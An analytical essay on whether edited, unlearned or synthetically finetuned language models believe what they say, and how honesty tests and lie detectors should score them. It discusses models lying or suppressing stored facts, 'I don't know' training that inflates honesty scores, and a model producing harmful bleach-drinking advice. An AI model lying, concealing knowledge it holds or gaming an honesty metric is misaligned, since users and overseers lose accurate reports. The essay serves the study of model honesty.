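Other accounts of belief don't require any particular internal representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies Robert Stalnaker's dispositional account to AI agents. On this account, a person believes something if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if that belief and their other beliefs were true. Smith and colleagues adopt Daniel Dennett's view for practical purposes. On his view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.

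Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, that would predict all of them. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

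logit(probability of yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and a and b belong to the question. If a is −1.1 and b is 1, the model says yes more often than no once z exceeds 0.75.

The most capable models passed. When Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability judgements, it predicted the model's decisions well, and z estimated from the decisions also predicted the judgements well. Their measure of how well the predictions ranked the cases was mostly between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. Weaker models did much worse, which matters because many editing experiments used small or old models such as GPT-2 XL. If no single degree of belief predicts a model's answers before an edit, the model may be neither lying nor mistaken afterwards.

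Nobody seems to have run this test on edited models. For it to work on them, z for "Marie Curie discovered krypton" would have to predict the model's direct answer, how it captions a museum photograph, and whether it accepts a bet.

We can infer beliefs from behaviour only if we know something about goals. A model might answer "krypton" because it believes that and wants to inform the user, or because it disbelieves it and wants to mislead them. We can usually guess what an animal wants, but a language model's goals are much less clear. Smith and colleagues add that a chatbot's actions are mostly text too, so researchers can't easily check whether what it does matches what it says.

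Role-play makes it harder to tell whether an edited model believes what it says. The researcher who described models as having belief-like tendencies but no crisp beliefs instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four usual measures of implanted belief, higher than a version trained on synthetic documents. The researcher then looked for a situation where pretending would conflict with a goal that developers normally train into models, such as avoiding harm, since a model that only pretends should stop when someone might get hurt. The model was trained on documents claiming that bleach works as a sports drink, and simulated users told it they were about to drink bleach undiluted. But the training didn't implant the claim very well, and in another trial a different model, R1, produced harmful text even in a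 scenario marked as fictional. Avoiding harm is therefore not a reliable enough goal to show what a model really believes.

### In-between beliefs and divided minds

Pepp mentions another reading of the professor's case, on which there is no definite fact about what she believes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that such cases are common. A person may have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others, and there may be no further fact about whether they really believe it. On this view, the question "Does the edited model believe in krypton?" may have no yes-or-no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the model.

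A different approach divides the mind by purpose. David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but different beliefs guided him on different occasions. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) describes a man called Jack who can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but who replies at once that Beatrice Ogden lives there if someone asks how he knows her. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table that lists the information available in each kind of situation. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives each situation its own set of degrees of belief.

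An edited model could similarly give krypton a probability of 0.95 when completing "Marie Curie discovered", but still rely on the claim that she discovered radium when asked who discovered radium. Andy Egan has suggested that beings like us may need divided minds because our senses give us beliefs immediately and aren't perfectly reliable. A weight edit also inserts its content directly, without the model first weighing it against anything else.

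A table with enough rows can describe any behaviour without explaining it, so Elga and Rayo want the situations to be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. "Uses krypton whenever the sentence starts from Curie" might qualify, but a separate row for every prompt would not. Smolin and Wilder offer one way to check whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. When they gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, their predictions didn't noticeably improve. If using two numbers improved predictions after an edit, that would be evidence that the edit had divided the model's belief.

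### Does editing revise a belief?

Researchers often describe knowledge editing as belief revision, which is what a rational person does on learning something new. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems with this description, some of which concern whether a model has beliefs to edit. A language model learned from the writing of millions of people, so it may simulate many authors without having its own beliefs. If so, it would be unclear whether an edit linking Curie with krypton had changed the belief of a simulated chemistry teacher or a simulated conspiracy theorist. Or the model may be more like a database, in which case any contradictions are the fault of the people who built it. Training chatbots to give truthful and consistent answers makes them more like agents with beliefs, but nobody knows how much more.

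Even if a model has beliefs, a few training steps that raise the probability of "krypton" may not revise them. Ordinary training uses a fixed collection of text and doesn't require the model to reconcile new information with old. An edit may also change only one of the ways a model expresses confidence. For example, the edited model could assign "krypton" a probability of 95% and then write that it isn't sure.

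It is also often unclear what else should change when a fact is edited. If Curie discovered krypton, William Ramsay and Morris Travers might have discovered something else, or they might only have confirmed her work. Hase and colleagues make the same point with the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, Canadian or something else. When testers mark a model's answers about the consequences of an edit as wrong, those answers may still be consistent with the edit but differ from what the testers had in mind.

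To get around this, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly artificial world. Where people had studied, for example, affected how likely they were to have certain occupations. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences and the requested edit supplied the right probabilities. Suppose 60% of an architecture school's graduates are architects, compared with 5% of other people, and the edit should make it 90% likely that Anna studied there. The probability that she is an architect should then be

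0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones, and the edits generalised poorly to related facts.

SDF avoids one of the objections, that edits arrive without any source or context, because its documents supply both. But negation neglect shows that models often come to accept a claim even when the documents include warnings that it is false, which is not how a rational agent would revise its beliefs.

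However, a bad way of acquiring a belief can still produce a belief. When people come to believe an advertising slogan through repetition, we still say they believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that a model's beliefs change sensibly while training is changing its weights. So Hase and colleagues provide strong evidence that editing isn't rational revision, but weaker evidence that an edited model has no new belief.

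### Five altered models

Here is how the accounts apply to five kinds of altered model:

| Altered model | Belief as behaviour | Belief as representation | Divided mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit: Curie discovered krypton | No clear belief | Not established | Krypton for some prompts, radium for others |
| SDF, plausible: Kansas passed the amendment | Believes the claim | Probably believes the claim | No division needed |
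| SDF, absurd: bake cakes at 450°F | In between | May represent the claim as false | 450°F when advising, 350°F when criticising |
| Trained to write "I don't know" | Knows the answer in some contexts | Depends on whether it represents itself as knowing | Can reach the answer only once it has begun |
| Hidden states scrambled by RMU | Probably no belief | Probably no belief | Access might return after further training |

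The shared mask is good evidence that the weight-edited model usually still stores the old fact, but applying the mask changes the model. Whether the edited model is lying, mistaken or neither depends on what it represents without the mask while it writes "krypton", and no one has tested this with a truth probe on simple edits like this one.

Finding that the model still represents Curie as the discoverer of radium wouldn't show that it is lying either, because she could have discovered both radium and krypton, just as she discovered both radium and polonium. An old answer directly contradicts a new one only when the question has a single correct answer, as with the result of a vote. To be lying, the model would have to represent the claim that Curie discovered krypton as false, perhaps because it still represents Ramsay and Travers as the discoverers. Until someone finds such a representation,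 "neither" seems the best verdict, because the answer looks more like a reflex than a lie or an honest mistake.

The model trained on the Kansas documents is the clearest case of a mistake. It kept stating the false result when warned, and adversarial probes on a smaller model failed to detect most claims of this kind. If a model like this is lying, its output contains no known sign of it. The verdict would change if the model produced the real result on some task without the researchers supplying it.

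The cake claim is harder to judge. SDF models apply claims like this in many tasks but often abandon them when asked to find errors in their own answers. On the dispositional view, the model is in between believing the claim and not believing it. A defender of divided minds could say it believes 450°F when giving advice and 350°F when looking for errors. If a contrary belief in any context is enough for lying, its advice is a lie, but Cooney and colleagues would also need evidence that it represents 450°F as false while giving the advice. The adversarial probe's "false" label might be such evidence, or it might reflect only traces of how the model learned the claim.

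"I don't know" is a statement about the speaker, so the relevant belief is about what the model knows, not about the author or element in the question. Using a patching test, Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to write this kept most of the facts it was supposed to forget, which suggests that its denials are often false. But Jack would still be telling the truth if he said he couldn't remember who lives in 23-H, even though he has the information. The model would be lying only if it internally represented itself as able to answer. On the traditional definition, lying requires a statement, so a model that refuses by saying "I can't help with that" is withholding information, and isn't lying unless it really could help.

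After RMU, the right answer was barely easier to recognise in two models' hidden states than answers they had never learned, though another model retained more. If one of those two models gives a wrong answer, it is probably guessing. Most philosophers wouldn't call that a lie, but some hold that any unqualified statement the speaker doesn't believe is a lie, and they might call it one if the model has beliefs at all.

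### Is suppression a lie?

Some researchers would call any suppressed truth a lie, with good reason. An edited model that still stores radium differs from one that never learned it, and calling both "mistaken" hides that difference. Users hear the same falsehood whatever happens inside the model, so a word that makes them suspicious may serve them well. The best example is Casademunt and colleagues' censored models, which could often tell that their own answers were false when the answers seemed to come from someone else. A person who told a reporter something and then marked it false on a test would be a liar, even if years of practice had made the denial automatic.

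The main objection is that a model can store a fact without believing it. A library may hold a correct biography of Curie, but its librarian isn't lying if he has never opened it and gives a wrong answer. For the model to be lying, the information would have to be available when it answers. The shared mask and the prefixes that mention the old answer show only that researchers can make it available. The definition that includes intent fits even less well, because a ROME edit works the same way whoever is asking.

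Calling the answer the model's lie can also distract from the person who is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for lies told through machines, as when someone enters false answers at a cash machine. If a developer knows that Ramsay and Travers discovered krypton and edits a model so that users will believe otherwise, the developer is lying to those users through the model. This is true whatever the model believes, and the description fits particularly well if the model is more like a database.

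Calling a model's statement a lie seems justified only if the model would rate that statement as false in the same context, without researchers first changing its weights or supplying the old answer. The censored models come closest to meeting this standard, though asking them directly about their own answers worked less well. Edited models haven't met it. Until they do, "suppression" is the better word, because it describes what happened to the information without attributing a belief or motive to the model.

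### How an honesty test should score an altered model

One way to classify an edited model's statements is to apply MASK, a standard honesty test. Ren and colleagues first put a model under pressure to state something false. They then ask about the same matter three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief. The model is lying if its statement under pressure differs from this belief, and inaccurate if the belief differs from the truth. If the replies disagree, the test treats the model as having no belief and doesn't count its statement as a lie.

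A model that answers "krypton" every time would therefore be scored as honest but inaccurate. That score is right if the edit displaced the old fact, but it could be wrong if the edit only suppressed it, because the model answers the neutral questions with the same edited weights it uses under pressure. Using the original model's belief as the standard wouldn't help, since every successful edit would then count as a lie, even one that corrects an error.

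Unlearning can also raise the overall honesty score, which is 100% minus the percentage of lies, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Suppose a model lies on 30 of 100 questions, states its belief on 50, and is evasive or has no belief on 20, for a score of 70%. If the developer then trains it to write "I don't know" on 25 of the questions where it used to lie, the score rises to 95%, but the model still states its belief on only 50 questions. Testers should also report how often the model states its belief, and treat "I don't know" as a claim about the model's knowledge that can be false.

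For edited models, the test needs another category, for answers where nobody has established what the model believes. Before using any other label, testers should check for the belief in ways the edit didn't target, such as asking the question in reverse or setting a task that depends on the answer. Probing hidden states helps if the probe also works on unedited facts. If these methods disagree, it is better to report "no settled belief" than to average their results.

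### When a developer may say "it no longer knows"

Saying that a model "no longer knows" something can mean that it can't answer when asked or, more strongly, that the information is gone. In the weaker sense, Jack doesn't know who lives in 23-H, but the information is still in his head. A company that says its model no longer knows someone's address will usually give the impression that the information is gone, so it should meet the stronger standard.

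A single method that recovers the address refutes the claim, as long as neither the method nor the prompt supplied the address. A failed attempt shows only that this method didn't work. The claim becomes reasonable when rewordings, further training on unrelated text, probes and patching all do no better on the altered model than on a retain model. Even then, the results show only that nobody could distinguish the model from one that had never seen the data.

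For facts from a model's original training, there is usually no retain model to compare with. A developer can then say that the model doesn't give the answer under the conditions tested, and should name those conditions. For most weight edits and "I don't know" training, the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the model no longer knows the answer.

### Edited models as test cases for lie detectors

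Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. One is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they detect something that merely accompanies lying. An edited model is a good test case for that purpose, because an auditor who wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model's facts can use any detector that reacts to the tampering, whether or not the altered answers are lies.

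Testing whether detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes requires examples with reliable labels, and a weight-edited model's answers have none. Counting those answers as lies would penalise a detector for correctly not flagging a reflexive answer. Smith and colleagues also warn against mixing trained reactions with strategic deception in one test, because the two may have little in common inside the model. A detector may also fail to react only because the case is unlike those it was trained on. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on models' own lies barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar cases.

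Edited models may be more useful as examples of honest error. A detector that responds to lying should not flag the false Kansas answer, but one that has learned to recognise falsehoods will. The best examples are plausible claims that have survived challenges, truth probes and practical tasks. Researchers could leave out absurd claims or give them intermediate labels. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* describes insincerity as a matter of degree when a speaker is uncertain, so a detector might reasonably score the cake claim between a clear lie and a sincere mistake.
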